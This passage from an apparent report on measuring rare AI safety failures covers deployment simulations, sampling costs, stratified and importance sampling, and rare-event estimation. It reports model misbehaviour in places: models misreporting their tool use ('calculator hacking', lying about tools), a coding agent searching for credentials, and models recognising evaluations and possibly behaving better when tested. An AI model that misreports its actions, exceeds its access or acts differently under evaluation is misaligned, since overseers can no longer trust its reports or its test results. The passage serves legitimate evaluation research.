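That result is weaker than it looks, because the methods gave different verdicts in only five of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five, but that would give a two-sided p-value of 0.06 even if the cases were independent. Three of the five were about extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on the challenging prompts and the study counted a tie as a wrong prediction. The simulated rates for extremism were all below 2 per 100,000, so in samples of about 200,000 those predictions depended on a few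 flagged answers. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation is probably because some kinds of failure are always far more common than others, which the previous model's rates would also have predicted.

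Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation would forecast better than assuming that every rate stayed the same as under GPT-5.2. The data did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A developer can't use this split, because nobody knows before release which rates will move. The split also favours the simulation, since it selects the cases in which "no change" is a bad forecast.

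Still, a warning about one large change may be more useful than a slightly better average. The judge flagged GPT-5.2 for lying about tools in 65 of every 100,000 answers. For GPT-5.4 the rate was 207, about three times as high. The simulation had forecast 198, while a forecast based on the old rate would have missed the increase.

A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts. The researchers made those estimates by fitting a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models. The forecasts they filed before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either alternative, and the one-sided p-value against the challenging-prompt estimates was 0.13. They improved the simulation after the release but before looking at any outcomes, which lowered the p-value to 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected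 an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse, and the p-value rose to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that this last result should not count as confirmation.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, low enough that a developer would have thought the problem nearly solved, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

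To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between that replay and real traffic must come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. The researchers suspect their software for generating answers, which differed from the software that serves users, and they have since changed it. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This estimate is encouraging, but only a forecast for a later release can test whether the change worked.

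### Failures that nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when there was no test for it. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, and their automated audit detected the behaviour. A fixed list of prompts could have detected it only if someone had anticipated the problem. This is one success with a fairly common behaviour, so it gives little idea of what the audit would miss.

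An audit of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour. The researchers calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, the chance of missing each one has to be below 0.5%. A behaviour meets that condition if its expected count is about 20, which is a rate of 0.0029% of conversations.

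The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for the same sample, nearly seven times lower, because it is based on a single case being enough for an audit to notice the behaviour. Requiring ten cases is more realistic for a behaviour that nobody has described yet, though it is still a strong assumption that an audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times.

Those 700,000 conversations took place after the release. By the same rule, a simulation of 200,000 conversations before the release could be expected to find only behaviours that occur at a rate of at least 0.01%. OpenAI says its experiments can measure a known behaviour down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. OpenAI still relies on red teaming and targeted tests to find such failures, and Williams and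 colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling.

### The same measurements with human raters

The table uses this study's rates for GPT-5.4 and the earlier sample-size formula to calculate what a traffic sample would cost if people rated everything. The margin of error is half the rate, which is a loose standard. For self-harm, it gives a range of 2 to 6 per 100,000.

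| Category | Flagged per 100,000 answers | Expected violations in 10,000 outputs | Outputs for a margin of half the rate | Cost at $5 per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 11 | 14,000 | $70,000 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 6 | 24,000 | $120,000 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 4 | 39,000 | $200,000 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 1.4 | 112,000 | $560,000 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 0.37 | 415,000 | $2.1 million |

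Raters who read 10,000 randomly chosen outputs would have a 69% chance of seeing no self-harm violations. Estimating the rate to within half its value takes about 415,000 outputs, which would contain around 15 violations. At the lower price estimated earlier for short answers, rating them would cost a little over $400,000 instead of $2 million. But the reading alone would take 17,300 hours, or 43 weeks for 20 people working 20 hours a week, and few developers would delay a release that long.

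Comparing versions is also expensive. The rate of hate violations more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, evaluators would need about 99,000 outputs from each version, which would cost nearly $1 million at $5 per output. Running both models on the same conversations could reduce that number. With the challenging prompts, evaluators needed only about 450 outputs per version to detect a rise in the same category, which is why developers keep using those prompts despite their faults.

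A sample of 10,000 outputs is enough for a rough estimate of the total rate of disallowed content. The rates for all 11 categories add up to about 312 per 100,000, or 0.31%. If few answers fall into two categories, the sample would contain around 31 violations and measure the total rate to within about a third of its value. It would be too small to give a useful estimate for any single category, except perhaps sexual content.

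This assumes that raters make no mistakes. At the 2% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, they would wrongly flag about 2,000 of every 100,000 answers. Those 100,000 answers would contain 39 real violations for hate and fewer than four for self-harm, so every flagged answer would need a second review.

The same doubt applies to the rates themselves, because every rate per 100,000 in this section is the share of answers flagged by an automated judge rather than a person. OpenAI had validated the judges for its system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect. If the self-harm judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 50,000, false alarms would make up more than half of its rate of 3.7 per 100,000. The judge may also miss violations, in which case the true rate could be higher.

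Checking the forecasts after release does not show whether the judge is right, because the same judge grades the answers both times. If it always misreads the same kind of answer, the forecast will still appear correct. The study therefore shows that OpenAI can predict roughly what its judges will flag, but not how often the model actually breaks the policy. In 700,000 answers, the judge would flag about 270 for hate. Having people read each of those once would cost less than $1,400 and help show how many were flagged wrongly, but it would not reveal the violations the judge missed.

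### Who may read the conversations

Human raters can read challenging prompts written for testing without risking anyone's privacy. A traffic sample contains what real people typed, sometimes in a crisis, and a human-only estimate for self-harm would require raters to read some 415,000 such conversations. In its study, OpenAI automatically removed account details and other identifying information before any analysis, and published only totals.

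Privacy also affects which conversations are in the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects that make them most nervous. If so, the rates for sensitive categories could be too low or too high for ChatGPT as a whole, and a larger sample drawn the same way would not reveal the error.

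Outside evaluators usually can't get such data. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting their conversations be published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

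The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts this accurate are useful for telling rare failures from common ones, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a new version is slightly worse than the last.

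Outsiders also can't normally see the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and some of the categories depend on it. For instance, the judge labels a claim a "fabricated fact" when the model's reasoning indicates that the claim isn't true. Without the reasoning, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who analysed more models, found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

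The old conversations also differ from current use. About two thirds of those that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. In the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Evaluators could reasonably use WildChat to study ordinary chat, but not to predict how a model will behave as an agent.

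Anyone can test any company's model on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 check each answer for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing high-stakes test conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. It's unclear whether everyday conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was an OpenAI model too.

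### When use changes before the release

A simulation with last month's conversations forecasts how the new model would behave on those conversations, but people may ask for different things once it is released, particularly if it can do something the old one couldn't. Holidays, news events and new tools also change what people ask for.

The replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations showed that such changes did less damage in this study than the flaws in the simulation. But all four models were chatbots from the same series, released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

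They also found that, for the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The reverse was true only for the most variable categories. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, and the weekly samples were small enough to add noise, so users were not the only cause of the variation. The researchers conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations would probably have been better than sampling from the previous model's whole time in use.

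Some of the difference between a new version's rate this month and the old version's rate last quarter will come from the users. Giving both models the same recent conversations removes that part.

The simulated conversations also differ subtly from real ones, because the old model wrote all the earlier answers and the new model adds only the last. If the new model tends to lead people gradually toward harmful content over many messages, simulating single answers could miss it. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, although OpenAI says this may matter more in future.

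### Prompts in the newest system cards

Most of the content-safety results in the GPT-6 Astra system card from September 2026 still come from challenging prompts. OpenAI built the main set around real conversations in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. It also used separate sets for users under 18, and long simulated conversations about mental health in which another model plays the user. The factual accuracy test uses conversations in which users had reported an error. The card gives the same warning about average traffic for all of these tests.

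Anthropic uses its standard tests to compare a new model with earlier ones, as Google DeepMind does in its content-policy tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, but reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

The GPT-6 Astra card also includes one deployment simulation, which covers coding work inside OpenAI. The company replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, using both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra also had minor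 flags on fewer tasks (13.6%, against 19.5% for Sol), but the monitor detected it searching for passwords and other credentials more often.

Human reviewers alone would find it almost impossible to measure rates this low. Having them read all the records for both models would cost about $21 million, at the earlier estimate of almost $200 for a 40,000-word log.

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chatbot, because what the agent does next depends on files, websites and other services that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. In an earlier experiment by Williams and colleagues, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to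 the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services. For Astra the figure was 42.6%.

OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, since its employees use Codex differently from its customers.

### Models that recognise a test

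A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, which is another reason to prefer real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional evaluations, which included mathematics questions, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception.

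The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as questions worded like an exam. Challenging prompts taken from real conversations would have fewer of these signs, and OpenAI says that many of its own tests avoid the problem for that reason. The comparison therefore counts more against artificial prompts than against difficult prompts that real users wrote.

The problem is harder to avoid with newer models. In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Astra might therefore have behaved well in some runs because it suspected a test. To check, OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had expressed this suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check works only if the models write down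 their suspicions, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

The figures are much higher in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined Astra for deception, found stated awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of the model's samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI's card for the next version, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

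## Sampling rare failures more heavily

Evaluators can measure a low violation rate more precisely by spending a large share of their labels on outputs that a classifier considers risky. The resulting sample greatly overrepresents violations, but the evaluators can correct for this because they know how heavily they sampled the risky outputs. In the example below, 10,000 labels chosen this way are as informative as about 66,000 chosen at random. At $5 per label, the smaller sample costs $50,000 and the random one would cost about $330,000.

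### Strata, weights and the best split

Suppose a developer generates a million outputs from real prompts and runs a classifier on all of them. The classifier flags 1% of the outputs, and 10% of the flagged outputs break the policy, compared with 0.01% of the rest. The million outputs contain 1,000 flagged violations and 99 unflagged ones, an overall violation rate of 0.11%. The developer knows none of these violation rates and can pay for 10,000 human labels. Assume for now that the labels are always correct.

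A simple random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about 11 violations. The estimated violation rate would have a standard error of 0.033 percentage points, which is 30% of the rate, and a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.20%.

In stratified sampling, evaluators instead divide the outputs into groups called strata, here the flagged and the unflagged outputs, and sample each stratum at its own rate. They estimate the overall rate as

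p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

where W_h is the share of all outputs that belong to stratum h, and p̂_h is the violation rate among the labelled outputs from that stratum. However many flagged outputs the evaluators label, the flagged stratum still counts for only 1% of the total. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator makes the same correction one output at a time:

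p̂ = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i

Here N is the number of outputs in the population, y_i is 1 if labelled output i breaks the policy and 0 if it does not, and π_i is the chance that output i had of being selected. The sampling weight, 1/π_i, is the number of outputs that a labelled output represents. An output with a 1 in 100 chance of selection appears in one sample in 100 on average and counts 100 times when it does, so its average contribution is correct. The formula also works when every output has a different chance of selection, for example one proportional to a classifier's score or an automated judge's uncertainty.

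The evaluators still have to decide how many labels each stratum gets. The variance of the stratified estimate is Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h, where n_h is the number of labels in stratum h and S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of a single label there. If a label in stratum h costs c_h, the split with the lowest variance for a given budget is

n_h ∝ W_h S_h / √c_h

One more label in stratum h lowers the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h². At the best split, an extra dollar must reduce the variance equally in every stratum, because otherwise the evaluators could lower it further by moving money from one stratum to another. Each label in stratum h costs c_h, so the reduction per dollar is W_h² S_h² / (c_h n_h²), and setting this equal across the strata gives the formula.

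If all labels cost the same, W_h S_h is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for the flagged outputs and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the unflagged ones. The flagged outputs should therefore get 23% of the labels, although they make up 1% of the population. Each labelled output then represents 4.3 outputs if the classifier flagged it and 129 if it did not.

| Split of 10,000 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Violations found, on average | Relative standard error |
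|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 9,900 | 11 | 30% |
| Strata in proportion to their size | 100 | 9,900 | 11 | 29% |
| Optimal split | 2,326 | 7,674 | 233 | 12% |
| Half each | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 13% |
| Flagged outputs only | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3%, but misleading |

Dividing the outputs into strata hardly helps by itself. Nearly all of the gain comes from labelling more of the flagged outputs. The exact split matters little, which is fortunate because the formula for it uses the rates that the evaluators are trying to measure, so they have to guess those rates from a pilot or from the previous version.

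The number of violations found is a poor guide to precision. The optimal split finds about 21 times as many violations as a simple random sample of the same size, but is only as precise as a simple random sample with 6.6 times as many labels. Dividing the labels equally between the two groups finds twice as many violations as the optimal split but is slightly less precise.

Labeling costs change the best split less than one might expect. If a flagged output cost four times as much to label as an unflagged one, perhaps because it needed a specialist, the best use of the same budget would be to label about 940 flagged and 6,200 unflagged outputs, for a relative standard error of 14.5%. Keeping the flagged share at 23% would give 15.3%.

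The method also requires many outputs that nobody labels. The developer has to generate and classify at least 233,000 outputs to find 2,326 flagged ones. Classifying them would cost about $2,300 at one cent per automated judgment, the price in Saha and colleagues' example.

The optimal split also makes it easier to detect changes between versions. With 10,000 labels per version in separate samples, simple random sampling has 80% power only if the rate rises from 0.11% to about 0.29%. With the optimal split, a rise to about 0.17% is enough.

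### The outputs the classifier does not flag

The unflagged stratum contains 9% of the violations but contributes 77% of the variance under the optimal split. Its 7,674 labels include less than one violation on average, and each one found adds as much to the estimate as 30 flagged violations. Even if the developer knew the violation rate among flagged outputs exactly and used all 10,000 labels on unflagged outputs, the relative standard error would be 9%.

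Improving the classifier may therefore be a better investment than buying more labels. The classifier in the example catches 91% of violations. If it caught 99% while still flagging 1% of outputs, the relative standard error would fall to under 6%. Getting the same precision with the original classifier would take more than four times as many labels.

About 46% of samples will contain no unflagged violations. The standard variance formula then treats the unflagged rate as known to be zero, so the interval is too narrow and misses the true rate more than a third of the time. A sample with no violations causes the same problem for the normal interval, but the problem is easier to overlook here because the sample contains over 200 violations.

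*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes this problem in Google's measurements of YouTube. In a simulation with 1,000 labels, the estimated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group contained no violations. Liu had the best results with a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which allows for undetected violations in each stratum. With small samples, this interval was slightly too wide, which is a safer error than being too narrow.

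A team that labelled only flagged outputs would learn nothing about the others. The raw share of violations in its sample would be 10%, about 90 times the true rate. Multiplying that by the share of outputs that were flagged would give 0.10%, with an apparent standard error of 3% of the estimate. The 95% interval would be about 0.094% to 0.106%, and such intervals would exclude the true rate about nine times out of ten.

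Sampling only flagged outputs could be a worse mistake when comparing versions. Suppose the new version's violations are subtler, and the rate among unflagged outputs rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. The overall violation rate would nearly double, to 0.20%, but the flagged-only sample would show no change. With the optimal split between flagged and unflagged outputs, reviewers would find about eight unflagged violations instead of about one.

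### How platforms measure violating content

Social media companies have estimated rare violation rates in this way for years. They measure prevalence, the share of all views that went to rule-breaking content. As Facebook (2019) explained, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. The equivalent for a chatbot is to sample from all its answers rather than from a list of distinct prompts, so that common requests count more. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) named only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as platforms known to publish such figures.

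According to Meta's methods page, *Prevalence metric*, for some kinds of violation Meta samples more content from places where they are more likely, such as Groups if they are more common there than in the main feed. Two people may review an item, and a third breaks ties. For the rarest violations, the samples often contain too few cases to estimate a rate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit.

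YouTube's method is the best documented. Google commissioned Barnett (2021), a statistician at MIT, to review it in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*. YouTube divides views into five strata, four by classifier score and one for videos without a score. Trained people review thousands of sampled views a day. Every day, YouTube recalculates how to divide the sample among the strata, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett illustrates the method with a hypothetical population similar to YouTube's.

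| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Labels, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

The overall rate is 0.20%, with a standard error of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample of 4,000 would have a standard error of 0.071 points, and would need about 1.7 times as many labels to match the stratified sample. The gain is much smaller than the 6.6 times in the earlier example because this classifier separates good content from bad less sharply, with a fifth of the violations in the lowest-risk stratum. Barnett tried nine strata instead of five, but the standard error fell by only 4%.

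One day's estimate is still rough, with a margin of error of more than half the rate. Averaging 91 days reduces the margin to about 0.011 percentage points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported for its most recent quarters. Its published rates were between 0.17% and 0.20% from early 2020 to early 2021. At 4,000 views a day, each quarterly figure would require about 364,000 human reviews, far more than any of the human safety evaluations described earlier.

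Barnett found the method statistically sound but did not have access to YouTube's underlying data and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviews. Liu reports that weighted sampling more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by more than 30%, which is about what doubling the number of labels would achieve.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

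Pinterest has replaced most of the human labels in this process with automated ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run daily for over a year. Each item that users saw that day gets a weight of

(views)^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

and its chance of selection in each draw is proportional to that weight. The risk score comes from the classifiers that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. Setting γ to zero makes the sample depend on views alone, while a larger γ favours risky items. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a score near zero can enter the sample. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection.

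The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, not their labels. If the classifier changes, the intervals may become wider or narrower, but the estimate should stay the same on average. When Pinterest updates the classifier, it tests this by calculating prevalence with both the old and the new scores.

Before Pinterest uses a language model's labels to measure a policy area, the model must reach a minimum standard on a gold set, a collection of items that policy experts have labelled. After that, people review a random part of each day's sample, and the company repeats the gold-set test with new items. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy.

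That margin is less reassuring when violations are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can then inflate the reported figure. Pinterest could correct for known errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula but prefers to monitor the error rates and leave the main figure uncorrected. It keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so readers can't tell how much these errors matter.

In three policy areas, weighting by risk as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. The confidence intervals narrowed in a simulation, but Dobi and colleagues don't report how much they narrowed in production. As the flagged-outputs example shows, finding ten times as many violations may be worth much less than collecting ten times as many labels.

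Separately, replacing human reviewers with a language model cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95%, which makes very large samples affordable. Pinterest collects between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day in each of the three areas, and calculates that it can detect week-to-week changes of 5.0% to 6.5% of the average rate. At $5 per human label, even 10,000 labels a day would cost $350,000 a week.

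The estimated sensitivity is a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, inconsistent labels on borderline items and changes in what people post cause more of the variation in daily figures than sampling does. Larger samples would not reduce either source of variation. Meta, like Pinterest, is turning to AI tools to measure prevalence, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) say that its next reports will reflect their use.

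### Where weighted samples go wrong

**Extreme weights.** If an output's chance of selection follows its classifier score too closely, an output with a very low score may almost never be sampled. Suppose the evaluators gave one such output in the million a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection. If it were selected and turned out to be a violation, it would count as 100,000 violations and add ten percentage points to the estimated rate. The method would still be unbiased, but its estimate would be slightly too low in most samples and far too high in a few.

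Liu's remedy is to draw 10% to 50% of the sample at random, without regard to the score. If the random part is 10%, no output can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a simple random sample. The optimal split in the flagged-outputs example doesn't need this remedy, because each unflagged output has only 1.3 times its weight in a simple random sample.

To monitor the weights, Dobi and colleagues report an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the optimal split, it is about 7,800, even though the sample is as informative as 66,000 random labels. The formula assumes that weights are unrelated to labels, but here the outputs with the heaviest weights almost never break the policy. Evaluators can use it to detect uneven weights, but it may badly understate the precision of a good stratified sample.

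A heavy weight multiplies rater mistakes as well as real violations. In the example, wrongly marking one safe output in the unflagged stratum as a violation raises the estimated violation rate by 12%. Getting two more ratings of every output the first rater marked would remove most of these mistakes. But if each rater wrongly marked 2% of safe outputs, about six mistakes would remain in the unflagged stratum, raising the estimate by around 70%. An expert should therefore check every apparent violation in that stratum that remains after the second round.

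People who upload forbidden videos learn what the classifier misses, so Liu warns that violations may move into the low-risk group over time. A language model's violations can change suddenly with a new version. If evaluators allocate labels using old data, the formula gives none to a group that had no violations last time, so they will not find out if its rate has risen.

As long as evaluators label some outputs from every group, violations that the classifier misses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If the unflagged rate in the example were really 0.1%, ten times what the evaluators had assumed, the planned split would give a relative standard error of 18%, compared with 22% for a simple random sample. But a few thousand labels may easily miss a rare new problem. A kind of violation that occurs in one output in 10,000, and that the classifier never flags, would have a 54%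 chance of appearing at least once in the optimal split, compared with 63% in a simple random sample.

Barnett suggests that YouTube compare its 90-day violation rates with averages over shorter periods, such as 30 days, so that the split adapts faster. A developer testing a new version of a model has no recent data on it, but could label a pilot sample of a thousand outputs before setting the split.

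Pinterest uses one daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, age of content and part of the site. This works because the weights are valid for any subgroup, but each subgroup gets only some of the labels, so its estimate is less precise. In the flagged-outputs example, the estimate for a policy category with a tenth of the violations would have a relative standard error of about 38%. A language that accounts for 2% of outputs would have about 200 labels, only about five of them violations, and its estimate would have a relative standard error of over 80%.

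An overall classifier may also work much worse for some categories or languages than others. For rare categories, Dobi and colleagues suggest using larger samples, adding strata or combining data from several days. A developer with a release date can't wait to collect more days of data, but it could run a separate classifier for each of its most serious categories and treat the outputs each one flags as a separate stratum.

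### Failures too rare for any affordable sample

Stratification can't improve on the rule of three for failures that the classifier doesn't recognise. Under that rule, even 10,000 clean outputs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.03%. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating much smaller probabilities. Each relies on an assumption about failures absent from the sample, and the studies below used automated judges or simple rules instead of human labels.

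**Extrapolating from the worst prompts.** A prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if the model answers it a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested. The method, developed mostly at Anthropic, estimates this probability for each prompt in a test set and uses the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

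The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, plotting −log(−log p) for the highest probabilities against the logarithm of the number of prompts gives a nearly straight line. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. Between those two points, −log p shrinks by a third. If that repeats with every tenfold increase in prompts, the top 1 in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. A developer who had seen no harmful answers could therefore expect one or two per hundred tries from the worst prompt in 100,000.

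The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues tested the first assumption on deployments up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

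Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that directly. A smaller test sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' prompts change, for example because attackers adapt to the model. The forecasts also depend on only ten values, so an unlucky test set can make them inaccurate.

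**Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model.** Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one given prompt. They use importance sampling, which applies the logic of sampling weights to the model itself. The evaluators alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe copy, and weight each harmful answer by

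probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe copy

If the original model is a thousand times less likely than the copy to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a violation. The average over all sampled answers estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers to that prompt.

The study used 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Importance sampling matched the rates from those 10,000 answers with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and could estimate probabilities of a harmful answer of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

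The method works only if the unsafe copy produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If the original sometimes causes harm in a way that the copy rarely does, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Evaluators also need a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. The tests excluded requests that produced no harm in 10,000 ordinary answers, so they provide little evidence of the method's accuracy for rates below one in 10,000, although it produced estimates as low as five in a trillion.

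The probability of a harmful answer to one prompt is also a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had an estimated one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 19% chance for one paraphrase of the question. To obtain a violation rate for real use, evaluators would need to repeat the calculation over a representative sample of prompts, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work. If people labeled 500 answers per prompt, 10,000 labels would cover only 20 prompts.

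*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a randomly drawn input makes a model produce a chosen output. Its importance sampling draws more of the inputs that make the output likely, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. The study covered probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, and the researchers checked the results against more than four billion random inputs.

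Importance sampling gave the most accurate results, but it requires finding at least some inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that works without any such inputs. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them to create billions of artificial cases from 65,000 real ones. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary random sampling.

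The experiments were much simpler than a safety evaluation. The models had only one, two or four layers, the "behaviour" was a single token (a word or part of a word), and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found further problems in the same setting. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering inputs, so it estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. The assumption of independence tended to make estimates too high.

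Parulekar and Liu's alternative estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a higher one, and so on, six steps reach a probability of one in a million. The method was generally more accurate than its strongest competitor when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the competitor's tendency to overestimate became an advantage, and a developer worried about catastrophic failures might well prefer the competitor.

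In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same stepwise idea to full-size models without access to their weights. They tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They looked for extremely long answers and, in the open models, endless repetition. The prompts were token sequences generated from another model's vocabulary, not user questions. The researchers say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in deployment.

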